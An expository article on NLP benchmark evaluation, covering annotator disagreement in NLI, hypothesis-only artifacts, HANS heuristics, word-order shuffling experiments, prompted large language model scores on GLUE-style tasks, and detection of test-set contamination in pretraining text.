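Suppose a test has two possible answers. Everyone agrees on 80% of the examples, and on the rest 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other. The official answer to each example is the majority vote of five annotators. On a disputed example, five annotators will settle on the more popular answer only 68% of the time. The expected scores are:

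| Who takes the test | Agreement on disputed examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One new person | 54% | 90.7% |
| Five new people, by majority vote | 57% | 91.3% |
| A model that always gives the more popular answer | 68% | 93.7% |

The model scores higher than people because its answers are more consistent with public opinion than those of any small group. This does not require a better understanding of the sentences.

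In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 independent annotators judge NLI examples on a graded scale instead of the usual three labels. Disagreements often persisted when the researchers collected more ratings or changed how much context the annotators saw. If carelessness were the main cause, more ratings should have revealed a clear preferred answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend testing whether models can predict the whole range of plausible human judgements.

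Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new answers per example, using the same three labels. Their MNLI sample consisted of 1,599 development examples on which only three of the five original annotators had chosen the official answer. The new majority differed from the old one on 32% of the sample, and those examples make up about 5% of the matched development set.

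Two examples from SNLI, the older NLI dataset, show the difference between a doubtful label and a real disagreement. In the first, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label was "entailment", but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neutral". In the second, someone is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The new annotators split 50 to 50 between "entailment" and "neutral".

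The annotators got about 8% of the easy control questions wrong, so carelessness could explain the seven dissenting votes on the headphones, but it could hardly explain an even split.

But Nie and colleagues' results also count against Bowman's suggestion. BERT, RoBERTa and similar models were nearly perfect on examples where people agreed, but barely better than guessing where agreement was low. If the model in the calculation above guessed on disputed examples, it would score 90.0%, less than the panel. Predicting the majority may therefore explain less of the models' advantage on NLI than on QQP, where the labels seem to follow a convention that a model can learn from thousands of examples.

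Annotators also disagree for more than one reason. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) distinguishes uncertainty about a single reading from a choice between several readings. As an invented example of the second kind, take the premise "The coach told the player that he was wrong" and the hypothesis "The player was wrong". An annotator who takes "he" to be the player is sure of entailment, while one who takes "he" to be the coach sees no entailment. If 60% of annotators chose entailment, it would not follow that any of them thought the hypothesis 60% likely.

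According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), researchers still mostly ignore human disagreement when they evaluate large language models.

### Evidence of real improvement

These objections do not show that the higher scores were meaningless. On COPA, the best score rose from BERT++'s 73.8 to 99.4 by 2022. On WSC, it rose from 64.3, slightly below the score for always giving the same answer, to 98.6. People got every sampled example right on both tasks, so ambiguous or wrong labels cannot explain much of the increase. Both tasks also have fewer than 600 training examples, so a model has less opportunity to learn the habits of a particular group of labellers, though teams could use other training data.

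SuperGLUE tested whether progress on GLUE carried over to new tasks. BERT scored 69.0 without additional training on related datasets, compared with 44.3 for averaged GloVe vectors, even though SuperGLUE's tasks were chosen because they were difficult for BERT. Wang argues that larger-scale pretraining improved generalisation as well as GLUE scores.

Bowman judged in 2020 that pretrained models beat non-experts on nearly all language understanding tasks with a small set of possible answers. The models still failed often, "sometimes in bizarre ways", and did worse on examples unlike those in their training data.

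## Correct answers from surface cues

A model can do well on GLUE and still fail on unfamiliar sentences if it relies on cues that work only on similar data. For example, a film review that contains the word "thrilling" is probably positive, so a model can often label it correctly from that word alone. Researchers look for such cues by removing information a careful reader would need and checking whether the model still answers correctly, or by writing sentences in which the cue leads to the wrong answer.

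### Hiding the premise

Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in MNLI and in SNLI, the older NLI dataset. Each worker saw a premise and wrote one sentence that it entails, one that contradicts it, and one that is neutral (Poliak, 2020, *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*). In SNLI, the premises were photo captions.

People who write many such sentences fall into habits. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the worker contradicted it by writing that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". If workers often use "not" and "no" to contradict premises, a model can learn to treat these words as signs of contradiction. Researchers use the term "annotation artifact" for patterns like this, which come from how people wrote or labelled the data and reveal the answer.

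Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network that takes GloVe vectors as input. Without the premise there is nothing to infer from, so both classifiers should do about as well as always guessing the most common label.

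| Dataset | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

(Poliak and colleagues' MNLI figures are for the development sets.)

These accuracies include lucky guesses. Suppose a classifier labeled some examples correctly without guessing and gave the rest the most common label. To match Gururangan and colleagues' results, it would need to label about 50% of the examples in SNLI and 29% in MNLI's matched set without guessing.

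Gururangan and colleagues also list the words most closely tied to each label:

- Entailment: general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers used in place of words like "dog", "guitar" and "beach".
- Neutral: words that add a detail, such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite", and reasons that start with "because".
- Contradiction: "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", but also "sleeping", which rules out most activities, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

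The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some of the annotators' habits may come from SNLI's guidelines, which gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and offered "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence.

Of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MNLI, the most common appears in only 7.6% of the contradictions, so the classifier has to combine many weak clues.

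A good score without the premise shows that the clues exist, but not that a system given both sentences depends on them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which their classifier had answered correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. DIIN, the best of three NLI systems they tried, scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI matched examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. They conclude that earlier results had overestimated progress on NLI.

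DIIN's 64.1% on the hard examples is better than it looks, though, because the hypothesis-only classifier gets all of these examples wrong by definition, and so would a system that used only the same clues. DIIN must have gained a good deal from comparing the two sentences. The easy examples may also be easier for ordinary reasons, such as simpler wording.

Gururangan and colleagues explain why deleting the examples that contain clues can make a dataset worse. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. Many of the easy examples are also valid, since "There is an animal" does follow from "There is a dog". The problem is the mix of examples, so the researchers suggest balancing the clues across the labels.

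The strength of the clues depends on how people made the dataset. Poliak and colleagues tested their network on ten NLI datasets, and on six it did better than always choosing the most common label. It scored 49.95%, no better than guessing, on a set of pronoun questions converted in the same way as WNLI. Hypothesis-only classifiers also did about as well as guessing on GLUE's diagnostic set.

Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model does not seem to help. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on NLI pairs written by GPT-4. GPT-4 apparently used many of the same giveaway words as the crowdworkers, and used them more consistently.

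Filtering a dataset after it is collected can weaken a cue. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a rule that predicts the label from how many words the two sentences share. The rule's F1 score was 57.0 on the unfiltered data, 54.1 on the normal version of the finished dataset and 39.7 on the hard version.

### Sentences that break the shortcut

Hiding the premise cannot reveal a shortcut that depends on comparing the premise with the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned three such shortcuts, which they call heuristics. They built a dataset named HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) in which each heuristic gives the wrong answer half of the time.

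| Heuristic | What the model assumes | A pair for which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

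The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is itself a special case of lexical overlap.

Training on MNLI encourages models to learn these shortcuts. Its training set has 2,419 examples in which all the hypothesis's words come from the premise. The answer is entailment in 2,158 of them, so a model that always predicted entailment for these examples would be right 89% of the time. About half of the other 261 are pairs like "I don't care" and "I care", where only the premise contains a negation. A model could handle those by adding a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first.

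HANS has 30,000 examples, generated from thirty sentence patterns. The answer is either "entailment" or "non-entailment", which merges neutral and contradiction, so guessing gives 50%. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%, and then tested it on HANS without further training:

| Heuristic | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
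|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

BERT predicted entailment almost every time. It scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Three older kinds of network also did very badly on examples where the heuristics give the wrong answer.

Some HANS sentences are awkward, such as "The lawyer by the actor ran", so the researchers also tested people. Three linguists averaged 97%. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions. HANS is therefore harder than MNLI for people too. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), so the heuristics probably don't explain their mistakes.

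McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples with the same thirty patterns to MNLI's training set, increasing its size by about 8%. After retraining, BERT scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could evidently learn to use sentence structure, but MNLI's original training set had too few examples that required it.

To check whether BERT had merely memorised the patterns, the researchers left some of them out of the added training data. BERT still scored 100% on swapped subjects and objects, a pattern that was not in its training data. But its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on passive sentences for which the correct answer was "entailment". The passive examples that remained in the added data all had the answer "non-entailment", so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from examples meant to remove the old ones.

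Training on the added examples also helped on another research group's sentences, which compare things like cats and dogs. Where lexical overlap gave the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. Training on exceptions to a shortcut can therefore teach a model something more general, but not reliably.

HANS shows that MNLI's own test set can miss a model's reliance on heuristics. If exceptions to the heuristics are as rare there as in the training set, a model that follows the heuristics loses very few points. HANS has an artificially high proportion of exceptions, so a score of 16% does not mean that BERT would misread most ordinary sentences.

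### One hundred copies of BERT

The original HANS result came from one fine-tuned copy of BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT model on MNLI. The copies differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The table gives the range of their accuracies, and its HANS results cover only examples on which the heuristics are wrong.

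| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Swapped subject and object (part of lexical overlap) | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Passives (part of lexical overlap) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

On MNLI, pairs of copies gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of the development examples. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all 100 were wrong on 526, some of which probably have incorrect labels. But on examples with swapped subjects and objects, one copy got nothing right and another got two thirds right.

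A single run is therefore weak evidence of what a type of model can do. The first HANS study found 0% on swapped subjects and objects, which is at the bottom of the wide range of scores from the 100 copies. Its results for subsequences are much more reliable, since even the best copy scored only 14%.

When researchers pick the MNLI run with the best development score for a GLUE submission, they are choosing among copies of a model that score within 1.2 points of each other but may treat word order very differently. Two systems with the same GLUE score could therefore have learned quite different rules.

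*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 copies. One uses grammatical structure fairly successfully on the overlap examples, and the other treats sentences more like unordered collections of words. The paper cites evidence that the groups sit in separate regions of low training error, so gradually changing a model from one group into one from the other would mean passing through models with higher training error. Small corrections during ordinary training are therefore unlikely to turn a copy that uses the shortcut into one that does not.

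In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary fine-tuning still scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the overlap examples whose correct answer is non-entailment. The paper's method searches the training data for shortcuts and trains the model to rely on them less. This raised the second score to 54.3% and lowered the MNLI score by 0.9 points. The 54.3% score is only slightly better than guessing, and it varied widely between runs.

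### Shuffling the words

Another way to test for shortcuts is to scramble a sentence and see whether the model changes its answer. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, did this with BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on seven GLUE tasks. For each task and model, the method was as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on normal text.
2. Keep only the development examples that it answers correctly, and discard some so that both answers are equally common.
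3. Shuffle the words of one sentence in each example, and leave any other sentence as it is.
4. Count how many answers stay correct, and average over ten different shuffles.

The accuracy before shuffling is therefore 100% by construction, and chance is 50% for the six tasks with two possible answers. The researchers define a sensitivity score:

$$s = \frac{100 - p}{100 - b}$$

Here *p* is the percentage of answers that stay correct after shuffling, and *b* is the percentage expected from guessing, which is 50. A score of 0 means that shuffling made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model did no better than guessing after shuffling. For RTE, the score is (100 − 75.7) / 50 = 0.49.

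| Task | Correct answers kept after shuffling words | After shuffling groups of three words | After swapping two nouns | Sensitivity to shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 | 0.99 |
| RTE | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 0.49 |
| QQP | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 0.34 |
| MRPC | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 | 0.32 |
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 | 0.32 |
| QNLI | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.21 |

STS-B has no right or wrong answers, but the correlation with human ratings barely moved, from 89.7 to 87.8.

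The percentages cover only examples that the models had originally answered correctly. For the five tasks other than CoLA, Pham and colleagues multiply an average accuracy of about 86% by 75% to estimate that a model can get at least 65% of answers right with one sentence scrambled. This is much less striking than 89.4%, since guessing gets about half right.

CoLA is a special case because shuffling usually changes the correct answer from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". A model that gives the new correct answer is marked wrong because scoring uses the original label. A good grammar checker would score near 50%.

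Pham and colleagues argue that, on the other tasks, a system that really understood language would reject a scrambled sentence or guess. This standard is too strict for some tasks. One of their SST-2 sentences says that a film's performances are thrilling, and a person who saw those words in any order would still call the review positive. Sentiment often depends on a few strong words, so the SST-2 result reflects the task more than the model.

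The results for noun swaps are harder to explain without surface cues. Pham and colleagues give the example "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", which keeps the grammar of the original question but ruins its meaning. On MRPC, the models kept 96.5% of their correct answers after such swaps. Half of those correct answers were "equivalent", so even if all the changed answers came from that half, the models still accepted at least 93% of those pairs. Some swaps preserve the meaning, as in "cats and dogs", but probably not enough of them to explain this result.

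Word order helps a little on these tasks. When Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be more sensitive to it, results improved on most of the GLUE tasks they tried, but not on SST-2.

### Recovering the original order

Shuffling the words of a sentence may remove less information than it seems to. Most readers can work out the sentence from the words "ate", "the", "sandwich" and "Maria". In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) asked how often a computer can do the same.

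Their method starts with the words in random order. It cuts the sequence in several places, rearranges the pieces, and uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to calculate how probable the new sequence is as English. It keeps the new order if the probability has gone up, and repeats these steps until 128 in a row bring no improvement.

The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on normal GLUE data and tested it on three versions of the validation examples. The table shows accuracy, except for CoLA, where it shows the Matthews correlation.

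| Task | Original order | Random order | Recovered order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| CoLA | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

BERT lost 18 points on MNLI when the words were shuffled, so it was using word order. Using GPT-2 to help restore a plausible order recovered most of that loss. Whitammer and colleagues conclude that trained models need ordered text, but that on most GLUE tasks word order adds little information beyond the words themselves.

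A model that gives the right answer for a scrambled sentence may therefore be ignoring word order, or it may be partly reconstructing the meaning, as a person would. The conclusion about GLUE still holds, because a system that receives only unordered words can do nearly as well as BERT on MNLI, QNLI and RTE. Such a system does need a good knowledge of English grammar, which GPT-2 supplies here.

The argument also has a limit, because no method can tell from the words alone whether an author wrote "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse" or "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat." Many HANS examples are of this kind. GLUE contains few of them, perhaps because they are also fairly rare in ordinary English. Three people compared 250 Wikipedia sentences with their recovered versions and judged that more than half of the sentences under 20 words kept a similar or identical meaning.

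### Pretraining on shuffled text

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha and colleagues pretrained versions of RoBERTa on text in which the words of every sentence were shuffled, then fine-tuned them on normal GLUE data. The average GLUE score without CoLA fell by only 3.3 points. They concluded that masked language modeling succeeds mostly because a model learns which words tend to occur together, not because it discovers grammar.

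Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) re-examined the same models in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. They froze each model, took its vectors for two words from a normal sentence, and trained a simple classifier to predict which word came first. With 10,000 training pairs, accuracy was 80% for normal RoBERTa, 72% for the version pretrained on shuffled text, and 50%, the same as guessing, for a version with no information about word positions. The shuffled model had therefore learned something about word order, even though shuffling was supposed to remove it from the text.

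They found several ways this could happen. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the text before RoBERTa split rare words into fragments, so the fragments of a word stayed together in the right order. In short sentences, shuffling often leaves some neighbouring words still side by side by chance. Sentence length also gives a weak clue, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

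Ravishankar and colleagues also tested the models on most of SuperGLUE and on WinoGrande, a larger set of Winograd-style pronoun questions:

| Tasks | Average loss from shuffled pretraining | Average loss with no position information |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE without CoLA | 3.3 | 18.6 |
| MultiRC and COPA | 1.75 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ, CB, ReCoRD, WiC and two sets of Winograd questions | 8.1 | 19.8 |

The small loss on GLUE thus depended partly on the choice of tasks. Answering pronoun questions requires word order because a reader has to know who did what to whom. WinoGrande and ReCoRD, which showed some of the largest losses, had also been filtered to remove surface cues.

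The models may have done well on GLUE because the tasks do not need word order, or because the models learned it during fine-tuning, which used normal text. The PAWS dataset helps to separate these explanations because it pairs sentences that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Ravishankar and colleagues report that models pretrained on shuffled text did only slightly worse than normal ones on PAWS as well. Fine-tuning must therefore be able to teach a good deal about word order when the training examples require it, as it did when McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to MNLI. Much of GLUE does not require it, and the larger drops in score on SuperGLUE show that fine-tuning cannot always make up for bad pretraining.

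### Shortcuts in newer language models

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and researchers normally give newer models instructions instead of fine-tuning them on MNLI. The newer models can still show the same pattern. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports HANS results for Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024. In one test, the model scored 98.9% where the answer was entailment and 42.3% where it was not. The second score is far better than BERT's 4% to 16%, but the model still predicted entailment much too often.

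Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, published the most detailed recent study in November 2026. They removed words from NLI examples and tested eight large language models, with fine-tuned RoBERTa models for comparison. They used MNLI and ANLI, whose writers deliberately looked for examples that models got wrong. To compare systems with different starting accuracies, they calculated how much of each system's advantage over chance remained:

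$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{normal}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{normal}}$ is the accuracy on the original examples, $s_{\text{changed}}$ is the accuracy after the change, and *c* is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is one third when there are three possible answers. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI was 87.8%, and its *R* without nouns was 72, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 72.5%.

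| System | MNLI accuracy | *R* on MNLI without nouns | ANLI accuracy | *R* on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
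| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

(For ANLI, the RoBERTa model is a larger one with more training data.)

People often can't judge an NLI example without its nouns, yet most of the models kept about half or more of their advantage on MNLI. They kept much less on ANLI, which has fewer cues. Size made little difference. The two OLMo models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data, kept almost the same share on MNLI. Shuffling the words produced an even larger contrast between the two datasets.

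Raw accuracy would have been misleading, because some models gave nearly the same answer to every example when the nouns were missing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, chose one label for 87% of the MNLI examples. Where a model's answer scores were available, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score across all examples, then choosing the answer with the highest result. DeepSeek kept 22% of its advantage without the correction and 49% with it. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 don't provide these scores, so their results are uncorrected and may be too low.

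A model might also recognise damaged MNLI examples because it saw the originals in pretraining. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style examples than on the others. When they removed function words, such as "no" and "some", this advantage reversed. Memorised examples cannot explain the reversal, but one would expect it if the models were using function words as cues.

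The experiment shows that the models can rely on cues when the nouns are missing. It is weaker evidence of how they handle complete sentences, which give them better information. Qwen and GPT-4o scored above 70% on unaltered ANLI examples, compared with 56.1% for the RoBERTa model, which was trained on ANLI. They are unlikely to have reached those scores using only the cues in MNLI.

Grok 4.7 was the only model tested that reasons before it answers, and the only one that kept nearly as much of its advantage on ANLI as on MNLI. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), an earlier test suite, found that showing a model a few worked examples was not enough to remove shortcuts, and suggested that step-by-step reasoning might work better. Grok's result fits that suggestion, but it comes from one model and 400 examples per task, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise interpreting it cautiously.

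## GLUE tasks given to large language models

BERT learns each GLUE task from labelled examples, often many thousands of them. A large language model such as GPT-4o can also work from a prompt, a text that describes the task and asks for an answer. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only instructions and the question, while a few-shot test adds a few worked examples. The model's parameters stay the same in both cases, so it has to infer from the prompt what the dataset's labels mean.

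### CommitmentBank from a prompt

CommitmentBank (CB), one of the SuperGLUE tasks, shows how much this matters. Each hypothesis repeats a clause from the text, and the label depends on how committed the speaker seems to be to the truth of that clause. In the example about the movie, the speaker doubts that a movie exists, and the official answer is "false". In another example, from Wang, a speaker asks whether "we are, setting a trend". The hypothesis is that they are setting a trend, and the official answer is "unknown".

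Both answers should be "unknown" by strict logic, because doubting something doesn't make it false. A prompt about whether the text contradicts the hypothesis invites this strict reading, while a prompt about what the speaker seems to believe leads to the official answers. Suppose 15% of the examples depend on the choice of prompt, and a model understands every text perfectly. It would score 85 with the first prompt and 100 with the second.

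A fine-tuned model can learn the convention from CB's 250 training examples, but a prompted model has to get it from the instructions, worked examples, or text about the dataset in its pretraining data. Its score therefore depends partly on how well the prompt's author knows the dataset. QQP is a harder case, since GLUE's human annotators could not match Quora's labels from short instructions either.

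Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness, because it also teaches a model the accidental cues in the training set. A prompted model's score can therefore be lower without being a worse measure of understanding.

Fine-tuning and prompting can produce very different scores even for one type of model. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tested DeBERTa on SuperGLUE with the prompts written for GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020). DeBERTa scored more than 20 points higher when fine-tuned. Some of that gap probably comes from learning the tasks, and some from the labelling convention.

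### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

GPT-3 made few-shot testing popular. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that its SuperGLUE score rose steadily with model size and the number of worked examples. On COPA, where a system picks the likelier cause or effect, GPT-3 came within a couple of points of the first-place model, a fine-tuned T5. It was weak at comparing two sentences, such as deciding whether one implies the other or whether a word has the same sense in both.

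In 2023, two research groups tested ChatGPT without giving it worked examples. Tedeschi and colleagues collected the results, which appear below beside the best score among the five leading fine-tuned systems.

| Task | ChatGPT, zero-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.8 | 92.4 |
| CB | 89.3 | 98.6 |
| COPA | 58.0 | 99.4 |
| RTE | 85.2 | 96.0 |
| WiC | 64.6 | 77.7 |

ChatGPT trailed on every task, but its COPA score looks odd, because guessing gives 50 and GPT-3, given worked examples, had scored far higher three years earlier. The prompt or the method of extracting ChatGPT's answers probably explains more of this result than an inability to tell causes from effects. *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (2023), which reports one of the two studies, recommends trying more varied prompts and leaves open how much worked examples would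 help.

### Results for newer models

Scores for later models are scarce. *Lost in Inference* found that no paper announcing a major language model after GPT-3 had included an NLI benchmark up to 2024. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) observes that developers have moved to broader tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. A search of research preprints up to November 2026 found no GLUE, SuperGLUE or MNLI score for Claude, Gemini, or GPT-5 and its successors.

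The best recent figures come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who gave eight models a short instruction and no worked examples. The last column shows accuracy on their newly written examples in MNLI's style.

| System | MNLI | RTE | New examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, smaller version, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 70.8 | not tested |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 90.6 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 91.3 | 100.0 |
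| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 87.0 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 | 98.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 85.6 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 88.5 | 99.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 88.8 | 98.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 80.9 | 98.8 |

(Except for Mistral and Grok, the last column corrects for a model's general preference for one answer.)

All eight models beat RoBERTa on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, but only three beat it on MNLI, which has 393,000. One would expect this if a large training set teaches RoBERTa a lot about how MNLI's annotators chose their labels.

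A simpler explanation for Muse Glimmer's low score is its bias towards one answer, which it gave to 63% of the MNLI examples, although each label is correct for only about a third of them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's figures imply that correcting for this bias raises its accuracy by nearly 15 points, to about 82%.

The results on the new examples also suggest that the lower MNLI scores do not mean the models cannot draw inferences. Grok scored 71.8% on MNLI and 98.2% on the new examples, with no correction in either case. However, the new examples are easier, because the researchers kept only those on which volunteers agreed with the intended label. Many MNLI labels are doubtful. *Lost in Inference* examined 40 MNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B got "wrong" and found some room for interpretation in every one. On a sample of disputed MNLI examples, replacing the official labels with the majority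 choice of 100 new annotators raised that model's accuracy from 64.0% to 69.7%.

Worked examples have mixed effects. The Llama and Mistral models in *Lost in Inference* did poorly on most NLI datasets without any, improved sharply with one, and gained little from more than three or four. Dikaios and colleagues found that the label of a single worked example affected the scores of most of the five small models they tested, and that an example of entailment worked best.

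On a legal task outside GLUE, GPT-5.4 did worse when its prompt included worked examples. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the model judged 83 of 154 contract clauses correctly (53.9%) with a standard few-shot prompt, and 143 (92.9%) with a prompt containing only the rule, the clause and a yes/no question. Two Claude models scored above 87% on the same task with the few-shot prompt. GPT-5.4's results show that testing with a single prompt can badly underestimate even a recent model's ability.

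### How test examples get into pretraining text

Benchmarks can leak into a model's training data in several ways. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of contamination:

- Guideline contamination: the model has seen the instructions given to the annotators.
- Raw text contamination: the model has seen the text that the dataset's makers used, such as a Wikipedia article, without the labels.
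- Annotation contamination: the model has seen the labels.

Guideline contamination matters more for prompted models than for fine-tuned ones. A model whose training data described how CB's annotators worked may have learned the convention that the prompt leaves out, even if that data contained no test examples.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues searched for GLUE test examples in C4, a text collection used to train T5. Google researchers made C4 from an April 2019 snapshot of the web, and it contains 156 billion words and word fragments. Dodge and colleagues counted exact matches, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and checked each part of an example separately.

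| Task | First text found in C4 (%) | Second text found in C4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI (sentence, question) | 53.6 | 1.8 |
| STS-B | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| MNLI (premise, hypothesis) | 15.2 | 14.2 |
| CoLA | 14.4 | – |
| SST-2 | 11.0 | – |
| RTE | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| WNLI | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| MRPC | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The QNLI figures reflect the dataset's sources, since its sentences come from Wikipedia, which C4 includes, while annotators wrote its questions. Reading a sentence does not tell a model whether it answers a particular question, so the 53.6% overlap is less worrying than it looks. Some of the other matches may be coincidences, since short, ordinary sentences turn up in any large collection of text.

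Dodge and colleagues also looked for labels in the web snapshot. They found copies of many GLUE and SuperGLUE datasets on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and searched the unfiltered snapshot for phrases from them. None of the matching pages contained the datasets. This is fairly reassuring about models trained on that snapshot, but provides little evidence about models trained on later text.

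*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used a stricter test, requiring every part of an example to appear in the same document. It checked 82 datasets against four collections of training text and did not find 67 of them. It found every COPA test example in one collection, RedPajama, and also found examples from WiC, WSC and RTE. The parts of an example are unlikely to appear together by chance, so the matches are probably copies from the datasets, with or without the answers.

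### How researchers detect overlap

Exact matching misses a copy with one changed word, so many researchers look for shorter shared sequences. GPT-3's developers flagged any test example that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts each test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and calculates the share that occurs in the training text:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{pieces found in the training text}}{\text{all pieces of the question}}$$

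A question counts as clean if η, the share of its pieces found in the training text, is below 20%, suspicious from 20% to 80%, and dirty from 80% upwards. If the training text contains 10 of a question's 40 pieces, η is 25% and the question is suspicious. A paraphrase or translation could still pass as clean. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) raises this problem for this kind of check in general.

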